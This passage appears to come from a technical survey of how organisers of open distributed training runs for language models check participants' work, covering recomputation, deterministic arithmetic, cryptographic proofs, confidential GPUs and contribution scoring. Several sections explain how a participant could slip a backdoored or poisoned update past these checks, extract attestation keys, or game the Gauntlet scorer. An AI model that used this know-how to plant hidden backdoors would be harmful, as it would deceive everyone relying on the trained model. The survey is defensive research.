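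An organiser who can't do that could save the difference between each submitted update and the validator's recomputed version, then average those differences for each participant to reveal a repeated push in one direction. Averaging a hundred checks of the same participant would shrink independent noise tenfold. With one check per round shared among 20 participants, collecting a hundred checks of each would take about 2,000 rounds, more than a third of Covenant-72B's run. A participant whose hardware always errs in the same direction might also look like an attacker.

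## Checking work by recomputation, cryptographic proof and trusted hardware

The organiser of an open run can check participants' work by repeating it because the training text is public, which a federated server can't do with private data. Repeating everything would double the computation, so the organiser has to decide how much to leave unchecked, or find evidence that takes less computation than training again.

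### Checking a random sample

Suppose a validator repeats 5% of all submissions. It picks them at random after participants have sent them in, and a repeat always exposes false work. A participant who cheats in k rounds then faces this chance of detection:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The probability is 5% for a single round and 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, over 60 rounds, which take about 21 hours at Covenant-72B's pace.

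| Dishonest rounds | Validator checks 5% | Validator checks 20% | Validator checks 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 12 | 46% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks work well against free riders, who have to skip work repeatedly to save much money. Cruz put the cost of Covenant-72B's minimum hardware at $50 an hour, so skipping a 20-minute round saves about $17. At a 5% checking rate, a free rider skips 19 rounds on average before being caught, and saves about $320. If the organiser holds a deposit larger than that, skipping work loses money on average. Cheating only now and then doesn't help, because it spreads the same 19 skipped rounds over a longer time.

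A poisoner may need only one round, and repeating a random 5% of submissions would miss 95% of one-round attacks. To catch 95% of them, the network would have to repeat 95% of all submissions. Detection is more likely if limits on update size force the attacker to go slowly. An attacker who needs 12 rounds to pull the shared model halfway to a backdoored version has a 46% chance of being caught by then. *SENTINEL* rejects random checks because some attacks damage training within a few steps, and rejects full duplication because it ties up half of the network's resources.

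The computation for a 5% check is affordable. With 20 participants, it means repeating one participant's work per round, so a single validator with the same hardware as a participant can keep up. Renting that hardware for a run as long as Covenant-72B's would cost about $97,000, compared with roughly $1.6 million for all the participants' machines. Moving the data is harder, because a participant's private state takes nearly nine hours to upload. That is longer than the average gap between checks on that participant, so the organiser would have to check less often or require faster connections.

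*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random repeats with a fingerprint of the weights after every update. The trainer's machine multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions, hashes the result and adds it to a signed log. A false update that touches only a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint, so a dishonest trainer has to alter many weights at once, which is easier to detect with a repeat. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. However, the practical version relies on an obfuscated signing program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and it assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter the program, which is a strong assumption in a permissionless run where trainers are strangers.

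### Why two honest machines get different results

The small differences between honest runs come largely from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

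A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and a different model of GPU divides it differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes of differing results between machines. Some machines compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different hardware.

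Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training on three NVIDIA GPU models produced different weights on each, even with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes an additional problem for Psyche. Participants exchange only compressed updates, so their copies of the model never match perfectly, and each participant's choice of what to send depends on its own copy.

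The simplest response is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation when a model answers queries, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a tolerance to blocks of fine-tuning. Both work on ordinary hardware, but an attacker can hide small manipulations within a tolerance. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) partly addresses this by having the checker keep a running account of the differences it has tolerated and certify the finished model only if they stay within a limit. Nous Research described a practical implementation of Psyche's similarity checks as "still an open problem".

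### Getting identical results

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between machines by recording how the trainer rounds. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Rounding eliminates most of the differences but enlarges a few. If one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns a gap of 0.0002 into 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

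This gave exact matches across the three GPU models for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones, so GPT-2's log took about 18 megabytes for every 512 tokens. At that rate, the log for one participant's round in Covenant-72B would exceed 400 gigabytes, and a larger model would require more log data per token.

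A dishonest trainer could also log false rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this only lets the trainer pick among models that differ in a few roundings, and that this isn't enough to plant a particular backdoor.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that numerical differences may not always stay within the extra digits. They instead use RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that makes every machine add numbers in the same order. Multiplying two matrices involves many separate sums. RepOps lets a GPU compute different sums at the same time but adds the terms within each sum one after another.

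The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers. By September 2026, Gensyn had used it to pretrain OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 GPUs. The company published a hash for every training step. Anyone can repeat a step on one machine, even an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get the same bits. No single auditor could repeat the whole run this way, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

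| RepOps test | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Training Llama-1B on an A100 GPU | 1.7 times |
| Training Llama-1B on an older T4 GPU | 4.7 times |
| Fine-tuning an adapter for Llama-8B on an A100 | 2.3 times |
| Training OPEN-1B on one server with eight H100s | 6.8 times |
| Training OPEN-1B on six such servers | 5.2 times |

The Llama tests used 32-bit arithmetic on both sides of the comparison. OPEN-1B's baseline was optimised 16-bit software, which is closer to what an open run would use, so the last two rows are a better guide to the slowdown. A fivefold slowdown is worse than doing all the work twice and tolerating small differences, although duplication leaves gaps that exact checking closes. OPEN-1B also used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and its final training loss was about 0.2 higher than a 16-bit version's.

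Exact results require much less extra computation if everyone uses the same hardware. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that deterministic settings slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by only 1.6% to 8.2%. Participants in Covenant-72B were already expected to have B200 chips, so a similar run could require one type of chip and one software version. Pluralis-8B could not have required this because it relied on a mixture of consumer cards. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, so the checker doesn't need the same GPU, but checking a full round this way would take far longer.

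### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Once honest machines produce identical results, two different answers mean that at least one is wrong. The organiser still has to find out which, preferably without repeating the training. Arun and colleagues adapt refereed delegation, in which several parties do the same job and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. If at least one party is honest, the referee gets the correct result.

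Suppose Ana and Ben both run the same 8,000 training steps. They use the same starting state and the same text.

1. Each sends a hash of the final weights and optimiser state. The hashes differ.
2. Each sends 20 earlier hashes, one for every 400 steps. They match up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200.
3. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. They match up to step 2,960 and differ at step 2,980.
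4. Both repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each one. They match at step 2,971 and differ at step 2,972.
5. Both repeat step 2,972 and send a hash for every operation in it. The first difference is at operation 412, a multiplication.
6. Both reveal their records for operation 412. The inputs are the same, (2, 3) and (4, 5), but Ana's output is 23 and Ben's is 29.

The referee calculates 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 and rejects Ben's work. Ana and Ben each repeated 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%, and the referee did one small calculation. In a real model, operation 412 might be a large matrix multiplication, but Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

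Ben could also lie about the inputs or which operation came next. The referee has the specified model, so it can spot a wrong operation. It can trace a disputed input back to the starting state or to an earlier operation where both hashes matched.

If Ana and Ben submit the same false result, no dispute arises. With four colluders among 20 participants and random pairing, a colluder has a 16% chance of being paired with another. Assigning every job twice at least doubles the computation. Combined with OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, the run would take about ten times as much computation as an unchecked one.

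An organiser can avoid duplicating every job by accepting results unless somebody challenges them, which cryptographers call optimistic verification. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, an auditor who suspects a problem repeats the training and then searches for the first false step. Anyone could audit an open run, since the data is public, but auditors may want payment for repeating the training even if all the work turns out to be honest.

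### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the checker doesn't have to repeat the work at all. Matrix multiplication shows how this can be possible. Suppose a participant claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, this check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than computing A × B, and a false C almost never passes. Proof systems use related tests to cover an entire training step, including the backward pass and the weight update, and combine the results into a short proof. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the data and weights secret.

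Cryptographic proof makes the checker's job very easy but gives the participant much more work, because the participant has to commit to huge numbers of intermediate values and prove that they are consistent. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Proof systems also use a kind of whole-number arithmetic in which the order of addition makes no difference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the proof therefore covers a rounded version of the training, not the floating-point calculation that the GPU performed.

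Early systems handled simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) then cut the time to prove one update of a 10-million-parameter network to under a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which keeps the proof short regardless of the number of training steps. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step to produce proofs for an image classifier of similar size. Srivastava and colleagues reported 22 minutes per step for Kaizen and six seconds to check a comparable step with their own method.

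Cryptographic proofs of training became feasible for language models when researchers restricted the proofs to adapters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point, because the large base model stays fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the forward pass, backward pass and update of an adapter. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one training step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds with a small adapter, and a laptop checked a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds.

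The newest system in the table, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), doesn't check the training process. The trainer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses some test text, then proves, without revealing the weights, how well the model predicts that text. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) also sought a proof that doesn't take more work as the number of training steps grows.

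| System | What it proves | Largest model reported | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training update | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One update of an adapter | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The method in the last row could help an auditor confirm that a hidden model performs as advertised, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor unless the auditor happened to choose text containing the trigger.

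Proving full pretraining is still far from practical. A Covenant-72B participant trains on 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens per round. At 16.8 seconds per sequence, proving that work would take 27 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the training. This assumes that the participant trains only a small adapter and that a 72-billion-parameter model takes no longer to prove than the model that was timed. The same paper says that restricting the proof to an adapter makes it about ten times smaller, so proving changes to all the weights would take about 11 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a general estimate that proving takes about 500,000 times as much computation as training. At that ratio, the proof for a 20-minute round would take 19 years. More machines could share the work, but participants would have to pay for them.

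Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could reduce the overhead during training to between 2% and 10%. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results while a device controlled by the auditor recorded traffic between the machines. Later the trainer would prove only some randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Nobody has built it. The proposal allows about three years for a working prototype, lists 13 open problems and doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, so it would need further work before an open run could use it.

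Open runs also have little use for the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive, unlike a hospital that joins with private records.

### Confidential GPUs and remote attestation

Trusted hardware runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. NVIDIA extended the idea from processors to GPUs in 2023. Its confidential GPUs also need a processor with Intel's or AMD's version of the technology, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

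In remote attestation, the hardware sends evidence of what it is running to someone elsewhere. An open run could use it like this:

1. The organiser publishes the training program and its hash.
2. The participant starts the program inside the protected environment.
3. The processor measures the program and signs a report with a key built into the chip. The GPU signs a report about its own firmware and settings.
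4. The organiser checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the published program.
5. The protected program trains on the assigned shard and signs its update with a key that the owner can't read.

Attestation reports show which software a genuine chip loaded. They don't show that the software is free of bugs, and the program has to check that it received the right text and starting weights. If the hardware, software and checks all work, the participant can't skip training or replace the update. Nobody has to repeat the round to verify it, and the private optimiser state can stay on the participant's machine.

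*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes the performance penalty of confidential computing as minimal. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), most of the penalty comes from encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU, and from a delay each time the GPU starts a task. A participant that trains for 20 minutes between exchanges probably moves little data between the two. But H100 chips don't protect the direct links between GPUs, so a participant with eight of them would have to send data from one GPU to another through the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's newer chips encrypt those links too.

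Older GPUs have no such mode. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) provides software-only attestation for A100s. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the GPU remains untrusted and a trusted processor repeats randomly chosen steps of its work, but the processor is so much slower that it can check only a few.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Manufacturers designed trusted hardware mainly for cloud customers who don't want to trust a cloud company's software or staff. In an open training run, the attacker may own the machine, keep it at home and have weeks to work on it.

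Some attacks need only control of the machine's software. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes WeSee, an attack on AMD's protected environment that let the attacker write to memory that should have been out of reach. The survey reports that it was unclear whether WeSee would affect work on the GPU, but the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's security model does not cover sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to support claims about language models, does not cover attackers who tap the memory connections or swap the GPU. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack on the memory connection, called TEE.fail. They placed an inexpensive device between a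 server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign their attestation reports.

Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a report for a program that never ran, and the organiser will accept whatever update comes with it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all the security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Attestation still makes cheating more expensive, which may be enough to deter a free rider who hopes to save $17 a round. Someone who wants a backdoor in a widely used model has more reason to buy the equipment. An organiser can limit the damage by continuing to repeat a random sample of the attested work and to cap update size.

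### Attested hardware in federated learning

Federated systems mostly use attestation to let participants check the server, rather than the reverse. In Google's design, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the server's part of the work runs in trusted hardware and the code is public, so outsiders can see what it does with people's data. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar system, in which the operator publishes the server program and its hash, and each phone checks the hardware's signed report before sending anything.

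Physical attacks matter less in that arrangement because the server is in a data centre run by a large company, and a phone user mainly wants protection against curious employees, intruders and secret changes to the code. The company could still attack its own hardware, but it would risk its reputation, whereas a participant in a permissionless run may have no reputation to lose.

Researchers have proposed attesting the participants too. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) uses remote attestation to defend against hostile participants, and *ExclaveFL* (2024) uses trusted hardware to support claims about how participants trained a model. Attestation is more valuable in federated learning than in an open run because the server can't repeat the participants' work. It's more practical for a few hospitals with servers in locked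 rooms than for millions of phones of different makes.

### Costs, assumptions and gaps

Even a perfect check of the computation can't detect poisoned text in the assigned data, because an honest participant who trains on that text will pass the check.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a random 5% | About 5% more computation, plus uploads of private state | Participants can't predict the checks | 95% of one-round attacks; changes within the tolerance |
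| Recorded rounding | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long; very large logs | Differences between machines stay small | Any work that nobody repeats |
| Fixed order of operations | OPEN-1B took 5–7 times as long as with optimised software | The library supports everyone's hardware | Any work that nobody repeats |
| Refereed dispute | At least two copies of the work, with exact arithmetic | At least one of the parties is honest | Collusion among all of them |
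| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Days to years for one Covenant-72B round | The cryptography is sound | Differences between the proof's arithmetic and the GPU's |
| Proof of a finished model's score | About two minutes for the main operations at 13 billion parameters | The trainer commits before seeing the test text | How the training happened; most backdoors |
| Confidential GPU | A small slowdown; recent data-centre chips only | The owner can't extract keys or tamper with the chip | Physical attacks; bugs in the approved program |

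## Finding free riders and measuring contributions

A free rider, who wants a reward without doing the training, only has to send an update that the organiser accepts. The organiser could catch free riders by repeating their work, but a federated server lacks the data to do that. Federated learning researchers therefore looked for signs of missing training in the updates. They also developed ways to measure how much each participant helps, which an organiser can use to set payments. Gauntlet, the scoring system used in Covenant-72B, does some of both.

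### How to fake an update

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) gives two motives for free riding. A participant may have no suitable data or may want to save computing power. Only the second matters in an open run, because the organiser supplies the text. A free rider can fake an update using the shared models that every participant receives. In the table, w is the current shared model and w₋₁ is the previous one.

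| Fake | Pseudo-gradient sent | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | Every entry is zero |
| Unchanged model plus noise | Noise that shrinks as training goes on | It has no useful direction |
| Random numbers | Values between −R and R | It has no useful direction |
| Replay | w₋₁ − w | Two free riders send the same thing |
| Replay plus noise | w₋₁ − w + noise | Little, if the noise has the right size |

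Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, studied the first two fakes. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training still converges on average to the model that the honest participants would have produced alone, which suits a free rider who wants the finished model. In their experiments, one, five or 45 free riders joined five honest participants. Final accuracy was similar each time, but training slowed, and with 45 free riders the loss could not reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds. Training slows because the fake updates dilute the honest ones. If five of 20 participants send zeros and the run takes a plain average, the model moves only 75% as far in each round.

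A replay may help training slightly. If one of 20 participants replays the model's last change in a run without momentum, the model repeats a twentieth of that change, much as it would with a little momentum. Lin and colleagues expected replays to get past a server that only checks whether an update harms accuracy on test data.

Free riders have better updates to copy in an open run where participants can download one another's pseudo-gradients. They can take an honest update from the same round if they find it before the deadline. One person can also register twice and submit the same update under both names.

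### How well detectors work

Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, compresses each update with a neural network and flags updates that don't fit the pattern of the others. It also uses the standard deviation of each update's entries. In tests that trained a small digit classifier, it picked out one free rider among 100 participants, but with 20 free riders, no threshold separated them all from the honest participants.

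*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) tests for free riders more directly. In each round, the server sends all participants the same 100 "canary" examples, which they must train on in addition to their own data. In a large network, the gradients of different examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so an update should align with a canary's gradient only if the participant trained on that canary. The server measures this alignment for the canaries and for examples that nobody received, and flags the participant if it finds no difference.

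The table shows how this test performed against noisy replays, with 100 participants training a small image classifier on similar data. The F1 score is 1 when a detector flags every free rider and nobody else.

| Detector | 10 free riders | 20 free riders | 40 free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with canaries | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Loss on canaries | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Length of the update | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
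| STD-DAGMM | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The last three detectors look for outliers, which becomes harder when many participants cheat. The alignment test instead judges each participant separately. A free rider who trained only on the canaries could pass it, but not the loss test. The alignment test also worked poorly when honest participants added noise for differential privacy, with F1 scores of about 0.2.

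Participants can also start honestly and stop training later. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) tested an earlier detection method, WEF-defense, against this behavior. In WEF-defense, each participant reports how often each weight in one layer moved more than average during local training, and the server compares these reports. Because the server added up the reports over all rounds, two honest rounds at the start could hide free riding for a long time. Using only the latest report helped in many cases, but in some tests replays still escaped detection completely.

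Nakamura's own detector calculates what a replayer's report would look like and flags participants whose reports resemble it. It had an average F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. But when there were no free riders, it flagged 9% to 10% of honest reports, which would mean about two false accusations per round in a run with 20 participants. The method also relies on reports that participants write themselves, and Nakamura acknowledges that a free rider might learn to forge convincing ones.

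Nobody tested these detectors on a large language model. Random shards would make honest updates more alike, so a fake of the wrong size would be easier to notice, but a free rider could also estimate the right size more easily. Recasens and colleagues found that simple statistics often worked poorly when participants had similar data, while the alignment test worked better with similar data than with very uneven data.

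### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Dividing a payment among people who all did some work requires a measure of each person's contribution, which a detector's yes-or-no answer doesn't provide. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores participants from their updates alone, whereas most valuation methods compare the model's performance with and without a participant. The 2026 method could also find one free rider among five participants in the middle and later stages of training, though less reliably at the start.

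Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla contribute to a round. Ana's and Ben's updates overlap heavily, while Carla's adds something different. The organiser tries every combination of updates and records how many points each one improves the model.

| Updates included | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Ana | 6 |
| Ben | 6 |
| Carla | 2 |
| Ana and Ben | 7 |
| Ana and Carla | 8 |
| Ben and Carla | 8 |
| All three | 9 |

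A person's leave-one-out value is the improvement lost when their update is removed. It is 9 − 8 = 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 9 − 7 = 2 for Carla. Carla gets the highest value even though her update improves the model least on its own. The three values add up to only 4 of the 9 points because Ana's and Ben's updates can each replace the other.

A participant's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average improvement in the model when that participant is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the participants one at a time.

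| Order | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

These values add up to 9, so they divide the whole improvement. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give the general formula for n participants, where v(S) is the improvement from a group S:

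Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Three participants can form seven groups, but 20 can form 1,048,575. If merging a group's updates and testing the resulting model took one second, measuring the participants' contributions to a single round would take 12 days. Training a model from scratch for each group would take far longer.

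Federated variants avoid that retraining by working with the updates already submitted in a round. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) remove a participant's update from the weighted average and measure the change in loss. (This Huang is not the one cited earlier.) Other approximations sample the orders at random, and may stop partway through an order once further updates would add little. With 100 sampled orders of 20 participants, the server needs at most 2,000 tests, which would take 33 minutes at one second each. That is still longer than a Covenant-72B round, though several machines could share the work.

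### Copies and rare data

Sampling reduces the computation needed for Shapley values, but participants can still earn more by submitting duplicates. Suppose Ana registers a second identity and submits her update twice, and the copy adds nothing to any group that already has the original. Her two identities together earn 4.33 points instead of 3.5, and Ben's share falls from 3.5 to 2.67. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a simpler case, in which two sellers have identical data and each gets half the payment. If one seller lists a second copy, that seller gets two-thirds.

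Han and colleagues showed that this is a general weakness of Shapley values when copies add nothing and each new participant adds less as the group grows. Leave-one-out values don't have this weakness. Copying would lower Ana's total from 1 to 0, since removing either copy changes nothing. But two honest people with equally useful, interchangeable updates would also get nothing. The Banzhaf value, which averages a participant's contribution over all groups with equal weight, leaves Ana's total at 3.5 whether or not she makes a copy. Calculating it exactly requires evaluating as many groups as the Shapley value does.

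Shapley values can undervalue participants who hold rare data. Huang, Chen and colleagues studied participants who hold nearly all the examples of some class, such as a clinic that treats a rare disease. The model can't learn that class without them, yet their Shapley values were low early in training because their updates differed greatly from everyone else's. The values later rose to about the average, which was still low for the amount of data they supplied. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) addresses this by giving more weight to rare classes on which the model performs badly.

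An organiser who assigns random shards of one corpus will have few such participants. But someone who adds useful text in a rare language may earn little if the test text contains little of that language. With 20 similar updates, leave-one-out values would also be small and noisy, because the other 19 nearly make up for the missing one.

### How Gauntlet works

Gauntlet scores each update by applying it alone to the current model. This is like measuring each person's contribution as if they came first in a Shapley ordering, so Ana and Ben would each score 6 and Carla would score 2. Each score needs only one modified model, but overlap between updates doesn't affect it. Two copies of a good update would both get full credit, so Gauntlet needs a separate defence against copying.

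Lidin and colleagues first used it in a permissionless run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A round worked roughly as follows:

1. Participants upload their updates during a short window. The validator ignores anything early or late.
2. The validator makes quick checks on many participants. It penalises missing or badly formatted updates and models that have drifted away from the shared one.
3. It picks five participants at random and measures how much each one's update improves the model on random text and on that participant's assigned text.
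4. It ranks the five by their improvement on random text and adjusts their long-term ratings.
5. It combines each rating with the record of the assigned-text test, then sets payments.
6. The 15 highest scorers enter the average with equal weight. Everyone else's update is left out.

For the drift check, each participant sends two numbers from every block of the model's weights. The validator compares these N numbers with its own:

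sync score = (1/αN) × Σ |validator's weight − participant's weight|

This run used only the signs of the averaged update, so every round moved a weight by exactly the learning rate α. The score is therefore roughly the number of steps between the models. If α is 0.0004 and the average difference is 0.0016, the score is 4. Participants fail the check if their score exceeds 3, and each failure multiplies μ, the participant's running average from the assigned-text test, by 0.75.

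To measure the gain on a text, the validator takes a small trial step along the update, as described earlier. Lidin and colleagues made this step smaller than the learning rate because a single update is noisier than an average, and larger steps produced inconsistent rankings. Even so, the gains varied too much between rounds for direct comparison. They therefore used OpenSkill, a rating system for games with several players. The five participants in a round are like players in a match, and their ratings rise or fall with their finishing positions. The validator then updates μ and calculates the payments:

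score = μ × rating

payment share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same squares for all participants

In this made-up round, μ moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if a participant's update improved the model more on the assigned text than on the random text, and a tenth of the way towards −1 if it improved the model less. Ana trains on extra text, Ben copies Carla's update, Carla does the standard work, and Dan does the standard work with an outdated model. By luck, Ben's copied update improves the model more on his assigned text than on the random text.

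| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on random text | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 |
| Gain on assigned text | 0.0034 | 0.0021 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 |
| Old μ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| μ after the drift check | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| New μ | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Rating after the ranking | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Score | 13.8 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of payment | 55% | 0% | 35% | 10% |

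If the run averaged the top two updates, it would use Ana's and Carla's. Ben's update is exactly as useful as Carla's, but his record on the assigned-text test keeps his score low.

### What Gauntlet rewards

Gauntlet doesn't require participants to reproduce a prescribed calculation. They can use different chips, improve their software or train on more text, and the validator never needs their private optimiser state. The tests also need little computation. If the validator in a run like Covenant-72B used 50 sequences of 2,048 tokens for each of the two texts, measuring the loss on both before and after the update would take about 1% of the computation needed to repeat the participant's round.

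Early in the live run, the model's loss fell faster than that of a conventionally trained comparison model. Lidin and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were processing extra text or tuning their settings. The finished models did about equally well on three benchmarks. In a small simulation, a participant who processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one who processed 400,000, and a participant whose model was three rounds behind fell in the ranking.

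Gauntlet pays participants for reducing the loss immediately, which isn't always best for the rest of training. A participant who lowers their learning rate early may reduce the loss quickly but slow later progress.

The assigned-text test resembles the canary test in *FRIDA*, but Recasens and colleagues gave everyone the same canaries, so a copied update would pass. Gauntlet gives each participant different text, which should help detect both copied updates and replays, since a replay may reduce the loss but has no connection with the newly assigned text. The test is weaker in Covenant-72B, where Lidin and colleagues allowed assignments to overlap, because a copied update may include training on some of the text assigned to the copier.

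A free rider could also copy a good update, then train briefly on part of their assigned text. The update would then improve the model slightly more on the assigned text than on random text, at least some of the time, and μ would rise above zero. This is similar to training only on the canaries, which fooled Recasens and colleagues' alignment test. Encrypting updates until the deadline would prevent copying within a round, but people could still submit their own work twice.

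Squaring the scores discourages people from splitting their hardware among several identities. A participant 10 points above the lowest score gets 100, while two participants who are each 5 points above it get only 50 together. Squaring doesn't discourage duplicate submissions, however. Someone could train once on the text assigned to two identities and submit the result under both, perhaps with a little noise added. Each copy would do well on its own assigned text and could keep the full 10 points, for a total of 200 after squaring. The validator could look for suspiciously similar updates, but honest updates from random shards are also alike.

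The validator needs the assigned text, so this test wouldn't work for a hospital with private records. The organiser also has to trust the validator. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, several validators scored participants, but the one with the largest deposit chose the top 15.

### Harmful updates that score well

Lidin and colleagues concede two remaining risks: malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect, and a single bad update that enters the average before the sender's score drops. The second exists because scores depend on past rounds. If the validator tests five of 20 participants at random, a trusted participant who sends one harmful update has a 75% chance of avoiding the loss test that round. Even failing the assigned-text test would only lower Ana's μ from 0.46 to 0.31. The run therefore scaled every update to the same length before averaging, so one enormous update couldn't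 dominate the average.

Scaling doesn't help against a backdoor that leaves ordinary loss unchanged, and ranking may favour an attacker who plants one. If the backdoor slightly reduces the gain on ordinary text, the attacker can make up for it by processing more honest text than other participants. The backdoored update then ranks high enough to be regularly included in the average, and the run's payments cover some of the cost of the attack.

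The published simulations of Gauntlet included no backdoored updates, so they don't measure how highly one would rank. The nearest evidence is Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on a clothing classifier, which often passed the server's accuracy check. That check was much looser than Gauntlet's ranking by small differences in loss. An organiser who planted a harmless backdoor as a test could also record how highly the backdoored updates ranked and how often they entered the average.

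## Training in which each participant holds only some layers

Gauntlet can score a participant's update because the update covers the whole model. Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, gives each participant only one group of layers, called a stage, so no participant submits an update to the whole model. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, lets people help train a model too large for their machines, but it doesn't produce the information that most defences from federated learning require.

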